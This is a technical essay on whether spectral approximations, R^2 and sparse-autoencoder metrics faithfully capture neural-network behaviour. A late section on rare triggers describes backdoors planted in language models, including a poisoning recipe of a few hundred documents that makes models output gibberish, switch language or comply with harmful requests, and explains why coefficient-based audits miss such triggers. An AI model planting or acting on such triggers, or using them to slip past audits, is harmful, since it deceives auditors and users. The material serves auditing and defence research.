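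The true agreement can be much higher than the bound. In the majority vote of 101 bits, the single-bit terms hold 64% of the energy, so the theorem guarantees only 64% agreement. But the sum of those terms has the same sign as the vote on every input, so the true agreement is 100%. The worst case is when $g$ is exactly right on most inputs and 0 on the rest, and we break every tie the wrong way. One of O'Donnell's exercises improves the bound by comparing $g$ with a random threshold between −1 and 1 instead of with 0. The expected disagreement is then at most half the average absolute error, or $\varepsilon/2$ in this worst case.

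### Two logits that share a large term

The scores from which a model picks its output are called logits. To turn them into probabilities, the model takes the exponential of each logit and divides by the total. Suppose there are two possible outputs, with logits

$$a=10s+0.5t,\qquad b=10s-0.5t,$$

where $s$ and $t$ are independent fair ±1 bits. Each logit has an energy of $100+0.25$, of which $s$ holds 99.75%. An analyst who keeps only the large coefficient gets $10s$ for both logits. They tie on every input, so the formula can't predict which output the network picks. The network's choice depends on $a-b=t$, the term that the analyst dropped.

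The large term does not affect the probabilities either, because adding the same number to both logits multiplies both exponentials by the same factor. The network gives the higher logit a probability of 73%, while the formula gives each output 50%. If we multiply both logits by ten, $R^2$ stays at 99.75% and the formula still gives 50%, but the network's probability for the higher logit rises above 99.99%.

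The proof for ±1 outputs worked because a wrong sign always costs a squared error of at least 1. For logits, the corresponding quantity is the margin, the gap between the two scores. Let $d=a-b$, let $\hat d$ be its approximation, and suppose the gap $|d|$ is at least $m$ on every input. A wrong choice then requires an error of at least $m$ in the difference, so

$$\Pr_\mu[\operatorname{sgn}\hat d\neq\operatorname{sgn}d]\le\frac{\mathbb{E}_\mu[(d-\hat d)^2]}{m^2}.$$

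If some inputs have a smaller margin, we add their share to the right side of the bound. $R^2$ compares the error with the variance of the logits, but whether the choice changes depends on the error relative to the margin. In the example, the variance of each logit is 100.25 and the squared margin is 1. Dropping $t$ causes an error of mean square 1 in the difference, so the bound allows the formula to be wrong on every input.

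This example is artificial, but we can't assume that a shared term is small in a trained network. The usual training loss depends only on the probabilities, so the size of that term doesn't affect it.

### Agreement over a whole output

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and each token becomes part of the input for the next. Suppose an approximation picks the same token as the network 95% of the time. If the errors were independent, the chance of matching a whole output of 100 tokens would be

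$$0.95^{100}\approx0.006,$$

or 0.6%. The first disagreement would come at the twentieth token on average. For half of the 100-token outputs to match, agreement per token would have to be about 99.3%.

Real errors are not independent. They probably cluster in difficult passages, so more of the easy outputs match completely. If all the errors fell in 5% of the outputs, the other 95% would match completely. A per-token figure alone is therefore compatible with any share of complete matches from 0% to 95%.

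A mismatch between the approximation's token and the network's may not matter if the two are synonyms. But if the approximation inserts a "not" that the network didn't produce, the meaning changes, and every token it generates afterward is based on the altered sentence. Researchers usually measure per-token agreement on existing text, where each prediction is based on that text rather than on the approximation's earlier output, so the agreement rate doesn't include this effect. Measuring it requires letting both systems generate text and comparing the results.

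### What the common tests can miss

Researchers use the word "faithfulness" for how well an explanation matches a network, and they measure it in several ways. The *SPEX* results on masked text, for example, are values of $R^2$. Each measure has its own blind spot:

| Test | What it measures | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| $R^2$ | squared error in the scores, relative to their variance | small terms that decide between close scores |
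| Agreement on the top choice | how often both pick the same output | changes in confidence |
| KL divergence | difference between the two sets of probabilities | a reversed choice between nearly equal options |
| Loss after substitution | the model's average loss when the approximation replaces the original | changes that cancel across inputs |
| Effect of removal | change in output or loss when one component is missing | components that have a backup |

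All five are normally averages over inputs, so a failure on very rare inputs hardly affects any of them.

KL divergence compares the network's probabilities $p_k$ with the approximation's probabilities $q_k$:

$$\mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,q)=\sum_k p_k\ln\frac{p_k}{q_k}.$$

The divergence is 0 only when the two sets of probabilities are equal. In the two-logit example it is 0.11, and it rises to 0.69 when we multiply the logits by ten, so it registers a difference that $R^2$ does not. However, if the network gives two outputs probabilities of 50.1% and 49.9% and the approximation reverses them, the divergence is only about 0.000008 even though the top choice has changed. That change matters if the model always picks the output with the highest score, but hardly matters if it samples its output at random.

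For language models, the loss is normally cross-entropy, the average negative log probability that the model gives to the correct next token. Suppose the model gives the correct token a probability of 0.8 in one text and 0.4 in another, and the approximation swaps these values. The average loss is the same, although the predictions have changed in both texts.

Papers often convert this loss into a percentage. *Aligned Training* (2026), which proposes a training method for one kind of approximation, uses the formula

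$$\frac{H^*-H_0}{H_{\text{orig}}-H_0},$$

where $H_{\text{orig}}$ is the original loss, $H^*$ is the loss after substitution, and $H_0$ is the loss when zeros replace the activations (the values that a layer passes on). *Resurrecting the Salmon* (2025) uses the same scale, on which an all-zero output scores 0% and a perfect copy scores 100%. Replacing a whole layer with zeros can do enormous damage, which makes the percentage easy to misread. If the original loss is 3, zeroing raises it to 10 and the approximation raises it to 3.14, then the recovered share is 98%. The typical probability of the correct token has nevertheless fallen by about 13%.

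Removing a component and measuring the damage can understate or exaggerate the component's importance, even though it seems to test more directly what the network depends on. If a network stores the same information in two places and can read it from either, removing one copy changes nothing. If two components always contribute +5 and −5 to a score, they have no combined effect, but removing either one alone changes the score by 5.

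### Equal roles and unequal variance

Lampinen, Chan and Hermann (2024), in *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more*, studied two features whose roles in a network are known. They trained a small network on 32-bit strings to compute both features, each through a separate output. The easy feature was the value of one bit, and the hard feature was whether the sum of four other bits was odd, a parity of degree four. The network computed both perfectly on held-out strings. They then examined the last layer before the outputs, where both features have the same role, each determining one output.

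*Representation biases* (Lampinen, Chan and colleagues, 2025), a later discussion of these experiments, reports that the easy feature explains over 50% of the layer's variance in a linear regression, while the hard feature explains about 5%. In the paper's plot of the layer's first two principal components, the points form clear clusters according to the easy feature, and the hard feature has no visible influence.

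These figures are closely related to the energies in an orthonormal expansion. If a feature is true half the time and we code it as ±1, each unit's regression slope is its coefficient on that feature. The share of variance is then the sum of the squared coefficients over all units, divided by the total variance. If an analyst removes the hard feature's 5% and keeps everything else, the resulting description of the layer has an $R^2$ of 95%, but the score that the network computes from it for the second output is no longer correlated with the feature it should indicate.

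A signal with a small share of the variance can still have a large effect on the network's output, because the next layer can multiply it by a large weight. Its variance before that step therefore does not show how much it will affect the output.

Part of the gap came from the order of learning. When Lampinen and colleagues trained the network on the hard feature first, the gap narrowed, but the easy feature still explained more variance. Because a parity can be computed in several ways, each with its own intermediate steps, they also measured the variance explained by all 16 patterns of the four relevant bits, not just by the parity. By this measure, the gap remained large when the network had learned both features together but vanished when it had learned the hard one first. The layer therefore represents some of the computation of the hard feature as other functions of the same four bits,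 which a search for the parity alone misses.

*Representation biases* reports similar differences in transformers and image networks, and between features that differed in how often they occurred or the order in which the model output them. Some combinations of architecture, training method and task reversed the direction of the difference. The paper also discusses whether "bias" is the right word, since the unequal variances reflect real differences in how the network computes the two features. Whichever word is used, a network can depend completely on a feature with a tenth of the variance of another, so an analyst can't use variance to rank the features by importance.

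The experiment does not show that variance is always a poor guide, because its designers gave the two features equal roles. It also concerns a hidden layer, and an analyst who instead expanded the second output under fair coin flips would have found the hard feature immediately. If the sign of that output always matches the parity, the parity's coefficient equals the output's average absolute value, and no other parity can have a larger coefficient.

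### Quadratic approximations of a digit classifier

*Converting MLPs into Polynomials in Closed Form* (Belrose and Rigg, 2025) provides the most favourable evidence for the third premise. Belrose and Rigg trained a multilayer perceptron (MLP), the simplest kind of layered network, to recognise handwritten digits. It had one hidden layer of rectified linear units. They then approximated its ten outputs with linear and quadratic polynomials in the pixel values, choosing the coefficients to minimise mean-square error.

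The linear case has a simple form when the inputs are Gaussian. Let hidden unit $i$ have input weights $w_i$ and output weight $v_i$. From the formulas that Belrose and Rigg derive, the slope of the best linear approximation works out as

$$\beta=\sum_i v_i\,w_i\,\Pr(\text{unit }i\text{ is active}).$$

Each unit contributes its weights multiplied by the fraction of inputs on which it is active. This holds even if the pixels are correlated, as long as their joint distribution is Gaussian.

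The quadratic case was harder because 784 pixels give 307,720 products of two pixels, and solving for all their coefficients exactly requires a matrix of about 95 billion entries. The matrix is diagonal under a standard Gaussian, because the corresponding Hermite polynomials are orthogonal, so Belrose and Rigg started from the solution for that distribution. They then adjusted the coefficients by gradient descent on samples from a mixture of ten Gaussians, one for each digit.

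At the end of training, the quadratic approximation explained over 95% of the variance of the network's outputs on samples from the mixture. The linear approximation became much less accurate between steps 500 and about 4,000, while the quadratic one's accuracy stayed nearly constant until at least step 1,000. Belrose and Rigg interpret this as a phase in which the network learns to use relationships between pairs of pixels.

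The first of two tests of behaviour measured the KL divergence between the network and each approximation. It mostly tracked the unexplained variance, except in the first few hundred steps, when the unexplained variance fell but the KL divergence did not. Even in this simple network, fitting the scores better did not always mean fitting the probabilities better.

The second test took the ten input directions to which the linear approximation responds and removed them from the test images, most important first. Removing four directions brought the network's accuracy below 50%. Removing all ten brought it close to chance, although people could still read the digits. The accuracy of the approximations fell along with the network's. This is good evidence that the approximation found directions the network depends on, since removing ten arbitrary directions out of 784 would be unlikely to have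 such an effect.

Belrose and Rigg do not report how often the network and the quadratic approximation chose the same digit for the same image, and this rate cannot be inferred from matching accuracies. Two classifiers that are each right on half the images could be right on opposite halves and never agree. Explaining 95% of the variance does not guarantee agreement either, because agreement depends on the margins between the ten scores. I would be surprised if agreement were low on clear images of digits, where the margins are probably wide.

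It is also unclear how far the result extends, because the approximation covers a single hidden layer and Belrose and Rigg leave transformers to future work. They consider degree two the highest that is practical for layers with tens of thousands of inputs, so if a quadratic fits such a layer badly, their method can't improve the fit in practice.

### Reconstruction error and downstream loss

Researchers have compared energy explained with behaviour most often in work on sparse autoencoders. A sparse autoencoder rewrites the activations at one layer of a model as a sum of a few directions from a large learned dictionary. These directions overlap, so they are not an orthonormal basis, but the standard measure of success is still the share of variance explained.

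Delisle and Tan (2026), in *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, found a close parallel to the two-logit example inside real language models. A few activations are so large that most of the variance lies along a single direction, the first principal component. In the middle layers of the ten models they studied, this direction held between 70% and 99.9% of the variance. If $w$ is its share, the unexplained variance splits as

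$$U_{\text{total}}=w\,U_{\text{first}}+(1-w)\,U_{\text{rest}},$$

where each $U$ is the unexplained fraction of the variance in question. The autoencoders reproduced the first component almost perfectly, so $U_{\text{rest}}$ was about $1/(1-w)$ times $U_{\text{total}}$. For Qwen-2.5-7B, a model with seven billion parameters, they explained 99.96% of the total variance but left 33% of the variance outside the first component unexplained.

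Unlike the shared term in the two logits, the first component is useful to the model, which relies on it to control attention. Delisle and Tan therefore kept it, subtracting it from the activations before training an autoencoder on the remainder and adding it back afterwards. With the same number of active features, the new autoencoder increased the model's loss by up to 44% less than a standard one. The errors hidden by the headline figure were therefore affecting the model's predictions.

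In another comparison, rescaling the activations before training so that the large directions counted for less reduced the error outside the first component by 39% but raised the total error to 2.4 times its former value. Variance explained can thus rank the same two autoencoders in opposite orders, depending on whether it includes the first component.

The problem does not affect every published autoencoder. For several public collections, including Gemma Scope and Llama Scope, the typical unexplained fraction was only 2% to 5% higher outside the first component than overall. For Qwen Scope it was about 99 times as high on unfiltered text, though the gap nearly disappeared when Delisle and Tan left out the 0.8% of activations with extreme values. Qwen Scope's training had also excluded extreme values. Analysts can check for the problem with little computation by calculating the largest component's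 share before they report $R^2$.

The removal test was misleading in the same models. Delisle and Tan ranked each autoencoder's features by how much the loss rose when they were removed one at a time. In GPT-2, an average of 47 of the top 50 features had no counterpart in a second autoencoder that differed only in its random starting point and the order of its training data, compared with about 27 of 50 features chosen at random. This happens because each autoencoder builds the first component out of several features whose other parts cancel, and removing one of them upsets the cancellation. In four models, removing only the parts that should have cancelled caused 88% to 100% of the damage.

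Leaving such features out of the ranking made it much more consistent between training runs. It also improved the results when Delisle and Tan altered five features to switch a model's choice between "is" and "are". The success rate rose from 0% to 32% in one model, but only to 9% and 4% in two others. Even with the corrected measure, the features did not fully explain how the model chooses the verb form.

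*Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) tested four types of autoencoder on artificial data with 3,200 known features. Three of them explained about 67% of the variance but recovered almost none of the features, and one of those three found only three features. This is another case where a respectable $R^2$ was uninformative, although the test was whether a dictionary contains the right features, not whether a model would behave the same with it.

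### Expanding the decision instead of the scores

The best reply to the two-logit example is that the analyst expanded the wrong function. To find out why a network prefers one output to another, the analyst should expand the difference between their logits. In the example this is $a-b=t$, whose single coefficient fully explains the choice. The analyst can get the coefficients of the difference by subtracting one logit's coefficients from the other's, but has to do this before dropping small terms, because the dropped terms may include the ones that matter.

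This works well when the question is about two outputs, such as approving or rejecting a loan. It is harder with a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, which has about 1.25 billion pairs. Subtracting the average logit on each input removes any term that all the logits share, but not variation in outputs that are never chosen. Suppose the logits are $0.5t$, $-0.5t$ and $-50+10s$. The third output has practically no chance of being chosen, so only $t$ matters for the choice. After we subtract the average, $s$ still accounts for 99.3% of the variance.

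We could also expand the decision itself, coded as ±1, so that the sign-agreement theorem applies. But decisions tend to have more complicated spectra than the scores behind them. For example, the majority vote has a more complicated spectrum than the sum of its bits. A target may therefore satisfy the third premise, by the theorem, but fail the second.

A compromise is to keep the scores but weight their errors by how much they affect the output. Let $\delta_k$ be the error in logit $k$. When the errors are small,

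$$\mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,q)\approx\tfrac12\Big[\sum_k p_k\delta_k^2-\Big(\sum_k p_k\delta_k\Big)^2\Big].$$

The right side is half the variance of the errors across the possible outputs, weighted by the network's own probabilities. An error shared by all the logits cancels, and an error in an output with near-zero probability contributes almost nothing, so the formula handles both artificial examples.

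However, the weights depend on the input. With two outputs, the weight on a squared error in the logit difference is proportional to $p(1-p)$, where $p$ is the probability of the first output. An input on which the network is undecided counts about 25 times as much as one on which it is 99% sure. Weighting the errors this way amounts to changing the input distribution, and functions that were orthonormal under μ generally aren't under the new one. The analyst then has to fit the retained terms jointly, as with correlated inputs, instead of computing each coefficient as a separate average.

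Braun, Taylor and colleagues (2024), in *Identifying Functionally Important Features with End-to-End Sparse Dictionary Learning*, trained sparse autoencoders on GPT-2 to minimise the KL divergence in the model's output instead of the squared error in its activations. Among versions that raised the model's loss by almost the same amount, about 0.145, the autoencoder trained on squared error used 69 active features per token, and the one trained on KL divergence used 28. Many of the features that helped to reduce squared error were evidently unnecessary for the output.

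But the new autoencoders reproduced the activations of later layers much less accurately. Braun and colleagues warn that the model may have reached similar outputs through different computations. To discourage this, they added a penalty for errors in the later layers. The autoencoders trained with this penalty used 37 active features, raised the loss by slightly less (0.125), and matched most later layers about as well as the standard version.

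Much of the benefit can be gained with little extra compute. *Revisiting End-To-End Sparse Autoencoder Training* (2025) trained autoencoders in the usual way and added the KL divergence only for the last 25 million tokens, a few percent of the total. This removed 20% to 50% of the extra loss the autoencoders caused. Several other corrections gave similar gains, and combining them did not add much, which suggests they all fix the same simple error. On benchmarks of feature quality, some scores rose and others fell.

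## Rare triggers that leave almost no trace in the coefficients

A network can behave normally on almost every input but differently when the input contains a particular pattern, called a trigger. If the trigger has a probability of one in a million under the input distribution, the change in behavior barely affects the coefficients or the energy explained, because both are averages over inputs. The trigger hardly matters for typical performance, but a service that answers a billion queries would receive it about a thousand times, and an attacker who knows it can use it at will.

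### A trigger made of k bits

Suppose the inputs are fair ±1 bits, and the trigger is present when each bit $i$ in a set $T$ of $k$ bits has a particular value $s_i$. The function that is 1 when the trigger is present and 0 otherwise is a product of $k$ factors, which O'Donnell calls an indicator polynomial:

$$1_T(x)=\prod_{i\in T}\frac{1+s_ix_i}{2}=2^{-k}\sum_{S\subseteq T}\Big(\prod_{i\in S}s_i\Big)\chi_S(x).$$

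Multiplying out the product gives one parity for every subset of $T$, so there are $2^k$ coefficients, each of size $2^{-k}$. (The AND of two bits is the case $k=2$.) The total energy is $2^k\times4^{-k}=2^{-k}$, which is also the probability of the trigger. When the trigger is present, every term equals $+2^{-k}$, so the terms add up to 1, and on all other inputs they cancel to 0.

| Bits in the trigger | Number of coefficients | Size of each, and total energy | Random inputs per triggered one | Samples to estimate one coefficient |
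|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4 | 0.25 | 4 | 16 |
| 10 | 1,024 | 0.00098 | 1,024 | about 1 million |
| 20 | 1,048,576 | 0.00000095 | about 1 million | about $10^{12}$ |
| 30 | about 1 billion | about $10^{-9}$ | about 1 billion | about $10^{18}$ |

Now consider a loan network that reads 40 yes-or-no answers. It approves everyone who answers yes to question 40 and rejects everyone else, except that it also approves anyone whose first 20 answers match a secret pattern. With +1 for approval, the network is

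$$f=x_{40}+(1-x_{40})\,1_T.$$

The coefficient of $x_{40}$ is $1-2^{-20}$, and the other 2,097,151 non-zero coefficients all have size $2^{-20}$. An auditor who keeps only the $x_{40}$ term explains more than 99.999% of the variance. The sign of that term also matches the network's decision on all but about one in two million inputs, consistent with the theorem for ±1 outputs. The auditor would report that the decision depends on question 40 alone and miss the twenty answers that let someone get a loan by fraud.

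### The cost of seeing the trigger in the spectrum

With $N$ random inputs, the standard error of an estimated coefficient of this network is about $1/\sqrt N$. Reducing it to $2^{-20}$ takes $4^{20}$ samples, or about a trillion, and the coefficient would still be no larger than the standard error. MIT lecture notes give the same rule for ±1 functions, that an accuracy of $\varepsilon$ takes on the order of $1/\varepsilon^2$ samples. *A near-optimal Quadratic Goldreich-Levin algorithm* (2025) gives it for any function with values of size at most 1.

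A million random inputs would contain about one with the trigger, so computing the coefficient takes about a million times as much work as running into the behaviour by chance. The auditor still has to recognise the behaviour, though, because approving a loan doesn't look suspicious. The simplest check is to compare the network's output with the formula $x_{40}$ on random inputs until the two disagree, which should take about two million inputs. The auditor can then flip that input's 40 answers one at a time. The approval turns into a rejection only when the flipped answer is one of the 20 in the trigger, so 40 more queries reveal the whole pattern.

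Subtracting the formula first also reduces the number of samples needed to estimate the coefficients. The difference $f-x_{40}$ is 0 except on about one input in two million, so it adds very little noise, and two million samples bring the standard error down to $2^{-20}$. This works because the formula matches $f$ on all other inputs. If it left 1% of the variance unexplained for reasons unrelated to the trigger, the same precision would take about 11 billion samples, and a disagreement caused by the trigger would be hard to find among many harmless ones.

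### Threshold search for large coefficients

Estimating all $2^{40}$ coefficients of this network one by one is impractical. The usual alternative is to search for the coefficients above a threshold $\theta$, for example with the Goldreich–Levin algorithm, which Reing and colleagues adapted for neurons. The algorithm came from cryptography. According to *Finding Significant Fourier Coefficients* (2016), the early work did not mention Fourier coefficients, and Kushilevitz and Mansour were the first to explicitly treat functions with several significant ones.

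To decide whether to abandon a branch, the search needs the total squared coefficient of all subsets that extend its current choice, $\sigma$. It can measure this total without knowing the individual coefficients. Divide the input into the bits already decided, $u$, and the remaining bits, $v$. The total is then

$$W_\sigma=\mathbb{E}\big[f(u,v)\chi_\sigma(u)\,f(u',v)\chi_\sigma(u')\big],$$

where $u$ and $u'$ are independent and $v$ is the same in both. For a fixed $v$, averaging $f\chi_\sigma$ over $u$ removes every term that disagrees with $\sigma$ on the decided bits. Multiplying two independent copies squares what is left, and averaging over $v$ turns the square into a sum of squared coefficients. The analyst must be able to run the network on chosen pairs of inputs, so a fixed dataset is not enough.

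*Approximating Sumset Size* (2021) states that, for functions with values 0 and 1, the search very probably returns every coefficient of size at least $\theta$ and none smaller than $\theta/2$. The list has on the order of $1/\theta^2$ entries, because the squared coefficients add up to at most 1 and so at most $1/\theta^2$ of them can be as large as $\theta^2$.

Koriche and Bounia (2026), in *Learning Global Probabilistic Explanations*, extend the search to features with any finite number of values, provided the features are independent. For a ±1 classifier with $d$ features of at most $c$ values each, their bound on the number of queries is proportional to

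$$\frac{dc}{\theta^6},$$

apart from a logarithmic factor. The search has to measure energies as small as $\theta^2$, which takes about $1/\theta^4$ samples, and it may have to do this for up to $4/\theta^2$ surviving branches at each depth. Using the same samples for every branch at a given depth lowers the power from six to four.

For the 20-bit trigger, $\theta$ must be about $2^{-20}$. Then $\theta^{-6}$ is about $10^{36}$, and even $\theta^{-4}$ is about $10^{24}$. The loan network has only $2^{40}$ possible inputs, or about $10^{12}$, so even the better bound is about a trillion times the number of tests needed to check every input. These are upper bounds, and Koriche and Bounia found in calibration runs that 300 times fewer samples were enough, but that reduction is tiny compared with a trillionfold gap.

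Practical searches use much higher thresholds. Koriche and Bounia tested neural networks with 8 to 20 yes-or-no inputs, and their lowest threshold works out to about 0.018. Runs at that threshold took 4 to 41 minutes. Lowering it to $2^{-20}$ would multiply the number of queries by about $10^{17}$. *Interpreting Training Aspects of Deep-Learned Error-Correcting Codes* (2023) applied the Goldreich–Levin algorithm to a trained network with 100 input bits, starting from a threshold of 0.5 and using 800 queries. With 800 samples, the standard error of each coefficient is about 0.035.

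Such searches are still useful for their intended problem. Koriche and Bounia hid parities among other inputs, and their method found the relevant features in all 130 runs. A greedy method that adds the most helpful feature at each step succeeded in only 7 of 120 runs with parities of two or more bits, because no single bit of a parity helps on its own. A parity of 20 bits has one coefficient of size 1, while a trigger on the same 20 bits has about a million coefficients, each about one millionth in size. Both depend on interactions among all 20 bits, but the parity affects the output on every input, while the trigger almost never does.

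Their method can also miss a trigger because it looks for a small set of features $K$ such that two random inputs that agree on $K$ usually get the same label. They prove that two such inputs get different labels with probability $\tfrac12(1-W_K)$, where $W_K$ is the energy of the terms that involve only features in $K$. For the loan network, this probability is about one in a million when $K$ contains only question 40, so by this standard question 40 is an almost perfect explanation.

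### One rare token

When the trigger is a single rare token, its effect does not break up into many terms. Suppose a token appears at some position with probability $p$, independently of the rest of the text, and raises the network's score by $A$. Let $1_t$ be 1 when the token is present and 0 otherwise. The matching basis function is the rescaled indicator

$$\varphi=\frac{1_t-p}{\sqrt{p(1-p)}},\qquad\text{so}\qquad A\,1_t=Ap+A\sqrt{p(1-p)}\;\varphi.$$

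The coefficient is about $A\sqrt p$, which is small. But when the token is present, $\varphi$ equals $\sqrt{(1-p)/p}$, or about $1/\sqrt p$. Their product is $A(1-p)$, and the constant term adds the remaining $Ap$, for a total effect of $A$.

We can therefore rank terms in two ways, by the size of the coefficient or by the largest contribution the term makes to any output. Take a token with $p=10^{-6}$ and $A=10$, and compare it with an ordinary yes-or-no feature and with a 20-bit trigger that also raises the score by 10:

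| Term | Coefficient | Largest value of the basis function | Largest contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| ordinary feature | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 |
| rare token | 0.01 | 1,000 | 10 |
| any one term of the 20-bit trigger | 0.00001 | 1 | 0.00001 |

The ordinary feature ranks far above the token by coefficient and has 2,500 times its energy, but the token's largest contribution is 20 times the feature's. An analyst can compute the ranking by largest contribution from the same coefficients, since the largest value of each basis function is known in advance. Someone who suspects a particular token can also skip the expansion, insert the token into some texts, and see how the score changes.

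The second ranking doesn't help with the 20-bit trigger, because the trigger's effect is the sum of about a million terms with the same sign, each contributing almost nothing even when the trigger is present. If we knew which 20 bits belonged together, we could treat them as one variable with $2^{20}$ equally likely values. The trigger would then be a rare value of that variable, with one coefficient of about 0.01 and a basis function that reaches about 1,000, just like the token. But without knowing which bits to group, we would have about 138 billion ways to choose 20 out of 40.

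Large basis functions also make estimation harder. Koriche and Bounia point out that a basis function can reach $1/\sqrt p$ at a value with probability $p$, which makes error bounds based on the range of the samples poor. They therefore average the samples in blocks and take the median of the averages. This protects the estimate against a few extreme samples, but here the extreme samples are the ones that contain the token. If the blocks are so short that most don't contain the token, the median for $A\,1_t$ is exactly 0. This is consistent with their guarantee, which covers accuracy only to within $\theta^2/4$ and requires much longer blocks as $\theta$ falls.

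### Triggers that people have planted in language models

Language models can learn behaviour of this kind. In *Sleeper Agents*, Hubinger and colleagues (2024) planted triggers in models after pretraining, the first stage of training, in which a model learns from a huge collection of text. The triggers were more likely to survive safety training in larger models. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) planted triggers during pretraining by adding a few hundred documents to the training text. Each document contained up to 1,000 characters from the start of an ordinary text, then the trigger phrase, then 400 to 900 random tokens, so that the model would learn to produce gibberish whenever the phrase appeared.

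They trained 72 models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters. To measure the attack's effect, they added the trigger to 300 test prompts and recorded the rise in perplexity, roughly the number of equally likely tokens the model is choosing between. They counted a rise of more than 50 as a success. The attack failed with 100 poisoned documents but worked at every model size with 250, raising perplexity by more than 200 by the end of training.

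The larger models saw far more clean text, so the same 250 documents made up 0.0035% of the training tokens for the smallest model and 0.00016% for the largest. With the training text as the input distribution, the triggered behaviour became about 22 times less probable but stayed about as strong. By the rare-token formula, its energy would fall by the same factor and its coefficient by a factor of nearly five. A test based on average loss would have missed the behaviour in both models. Even if the loss on poisoned tokens were 10 units higher than normal, the average over the largest model's training text would rise by only 0.000016.

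Souly and colleagues obtained similar results with other behaviours. In one experiment, a model with 6.9 billion parameters learned to switch from English to German after a trigger. It rarely switched without the trigger or after a similar-looking one. In another, they fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to comply with harmful requests only when a trigger followed them. The attack's success depended mainly on the number of poisoned examples, and raising the amount of clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples made little difference.

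Attackers might not achieve this in practice. Continued training on clean text slowly weakened the language switch. Souly and colleagues also studied fairly simple behaviours and did not test whether triggers planted in pretraining survive realistic safety training. Still, the experiments show that ordinary training can produce a strong effect from data that has almost no weight in the average.

### Estimating the probability of a rare output

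Other work tries to estimate the probability of a rare output without waiting for one to occur. Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, tested methods for this on three small transformers with one, two and four layers. They used eight input distributions with independent tokens, such as random English words or random fragments of Python code. Each method estimated how often the model would rank a particular token highest as the next one. Wu and Hilton measured the true probabilities by running each model on about 4.3 billion random inputs from each distribution, and chose tokens with probabilities between $10^{-9}$ and $10^{-5}$. Each method was limited to about 65,000 runs of the model, so plain sampling would almost always give an estimate of 0.

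Two of the methods search for inputs that produce the target token. They draw inputs from a distribution $q$ that favours the target and correct for this by weighting each success by $p(x)/q(x)$, where $p$ is the original distribution. The first method samples tokens independently and uses gradients to raise the probability of those that increase the target's logit. The second takes a random walk through whole inputs, favouring those with a high target logit, so it can find combinations of tokens that work only together.

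The other two methods extrapolate from ordinary activations. One fits a bell curve to the gap between the target's logit and the highest logit. The other records the activations just before the logits, splits each into a part along one chosen direction and a remainder, and combines parts and remainders from different inputs as if they were independent. This turns 65,000 real activations into about 4.3 billion artificial ones, and the estimate is the share that would produce the target.

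Wu and Hilton scored an estimate $q$ of a true probability $p$ by $p/q-\ln(p/q)-1$, which is 0 for a perfect estimate. A score of 1.5 corresponds to an estimate about four times too low or eleven times too high. The averages over the eight distributions were:

| Method | 1 layer | 2 layers | 4 layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| best constant guess | 2.49 | 2.59 | 2.62 |
| bell curve | 2.36 | 2.50 | 2.48 |
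| recombined activations | 1.70 | 2.09 | 2.16 |
| input search, independent tokens | 1.37 | 1.70 | 1.92 |
| input search, random walk | 1.55 | 1.65 | 1.48 |

Searching for inputs worked best, and the random walk was the only method that did not get worse as the models got deeper. Wu and Hilton suggest that larger models depend more on interactions between tokens, which the search that treats tokens as independent can't account for.

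These scores overrate methods that return 0, because an estimate of 0 gets an infinite score. Wu and Hilton avoided this by first adjusting each method's estimates with a curve fitted to the true probabilities. Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, object that nobody would know the true probabilities in a real application. They propose a score that stays finite at 0 and lets the user choose how much more to penalize underestimating a risk than overestimating it.

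On the same benchmark, Parulekar and Liu found that both input searches often gave estimates of 0 for the rarest tokens. Recombining activations avoided zeros but gave estimates that were too high, especially for those tokens. Their own method also uses activations, but reaches the rare event in stages. It starts with samples from a distribution fitted to ordinary activations. It keeps those above a threshold for how close they come to producing the target, copies them, and moves the copies at random without letting them fall below that threshold. It then raises the threshold and repeats. The estimate is the product of the fractions kept in each round, so keeping a tenth in each of nine rounds would give $10^{-9}$.

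The ranking of the two activation methods depended on how errors were scored. When overestimates and underestimates were penalized about equally, the staged method matched or beat recombination at every model size. Recombination did better when underestimates were penalized much more, because its estimates were usually too high. An auditor looking for catastrophic failures might reasonably prefer a method that tends to overestimate.

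The benchmark is also less certain for the rarest events. At a probability of $10^{-9}$, the brute-force estimate comes from about four successes, so its standard error is about 48%. All of this evidence concerns single tokens, independent inputs and models with at most four layers, so we can't infer from it how well anyone could estimate the probability that a large model would carry out a harmful plan in response to natural text.

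### Changing the inputs or looking inside

Choosing a distribution that makes a rare trigger common would reveal its effect in the coefficients, but this requires knowing the trigger's pattern. If each trigger bit in the loan network matched the secret pattern 97% of the time, the trigger would appear in 54% of inputs, and its effect would show up clearly in the coefficients. Under any distribution, however, the probabilities of the $2^{20}$ possible patterns on those bits add up to 1, so the average probability of a pattern is $2^{-20}$. Reweighting without information about the trigger makes some patterns more likely only by making others less likely.

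Searches for a trigger rely on partial matches. If the target's logit rises a little when one token of the trigger is present, the search can keep that token and look for the next. With an all-or-nothing trigger, the logit doesn't rise until every token is present, so the search can't find the tokens one at a time. Wu and Hilton mention a model that outputs a hash of its input, a scrambled code from which nobody can feasibly recover an input that produces it. The probability of a given output is still easy to estimate by treating the hash as random. More generally, under standard cryptographic assumptions, an attacker can build a trigger that no efficient search will find by querying the network.

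The coefficients become useful again once a search finds a text that contains the trigger. Suppose the trigger has three words. Hiding each word in the text with probability one half, as *SPEX* does, leaves the whole trigger visible in one mask out of eight. By the formula for $k=3$, the trigger's effect then appears in eight coefficients, each one-eighth the size of the full effect, and the coefficient for the three-way interaction identifies the words.

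Inspecting activations does not, at least in principle, require a triggered input. One family of defences looks for "spectral signatures" of poisoned training data, where "spectral" refers to the spectrum of a matrix of activations (the directions in which the activations vary most), not to the coefficients of the network's function. Reing and colleagues similarly warn that "spectroscopy" in interpretability often refers to the eigenvalues of a matrix.

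Methods that extrapolate from activations use ordinary inputs to predict how a network would respond to an unusual one. If a hidden unit responds only to the trigger, and the sample contains no triggered input, the unit's output is always 0, which gives no information about how strongly it would respond to the trigger. The staged method may also visit some extreme activations that don't correspond to any real text, as Parulekar and Liu acknowledge.

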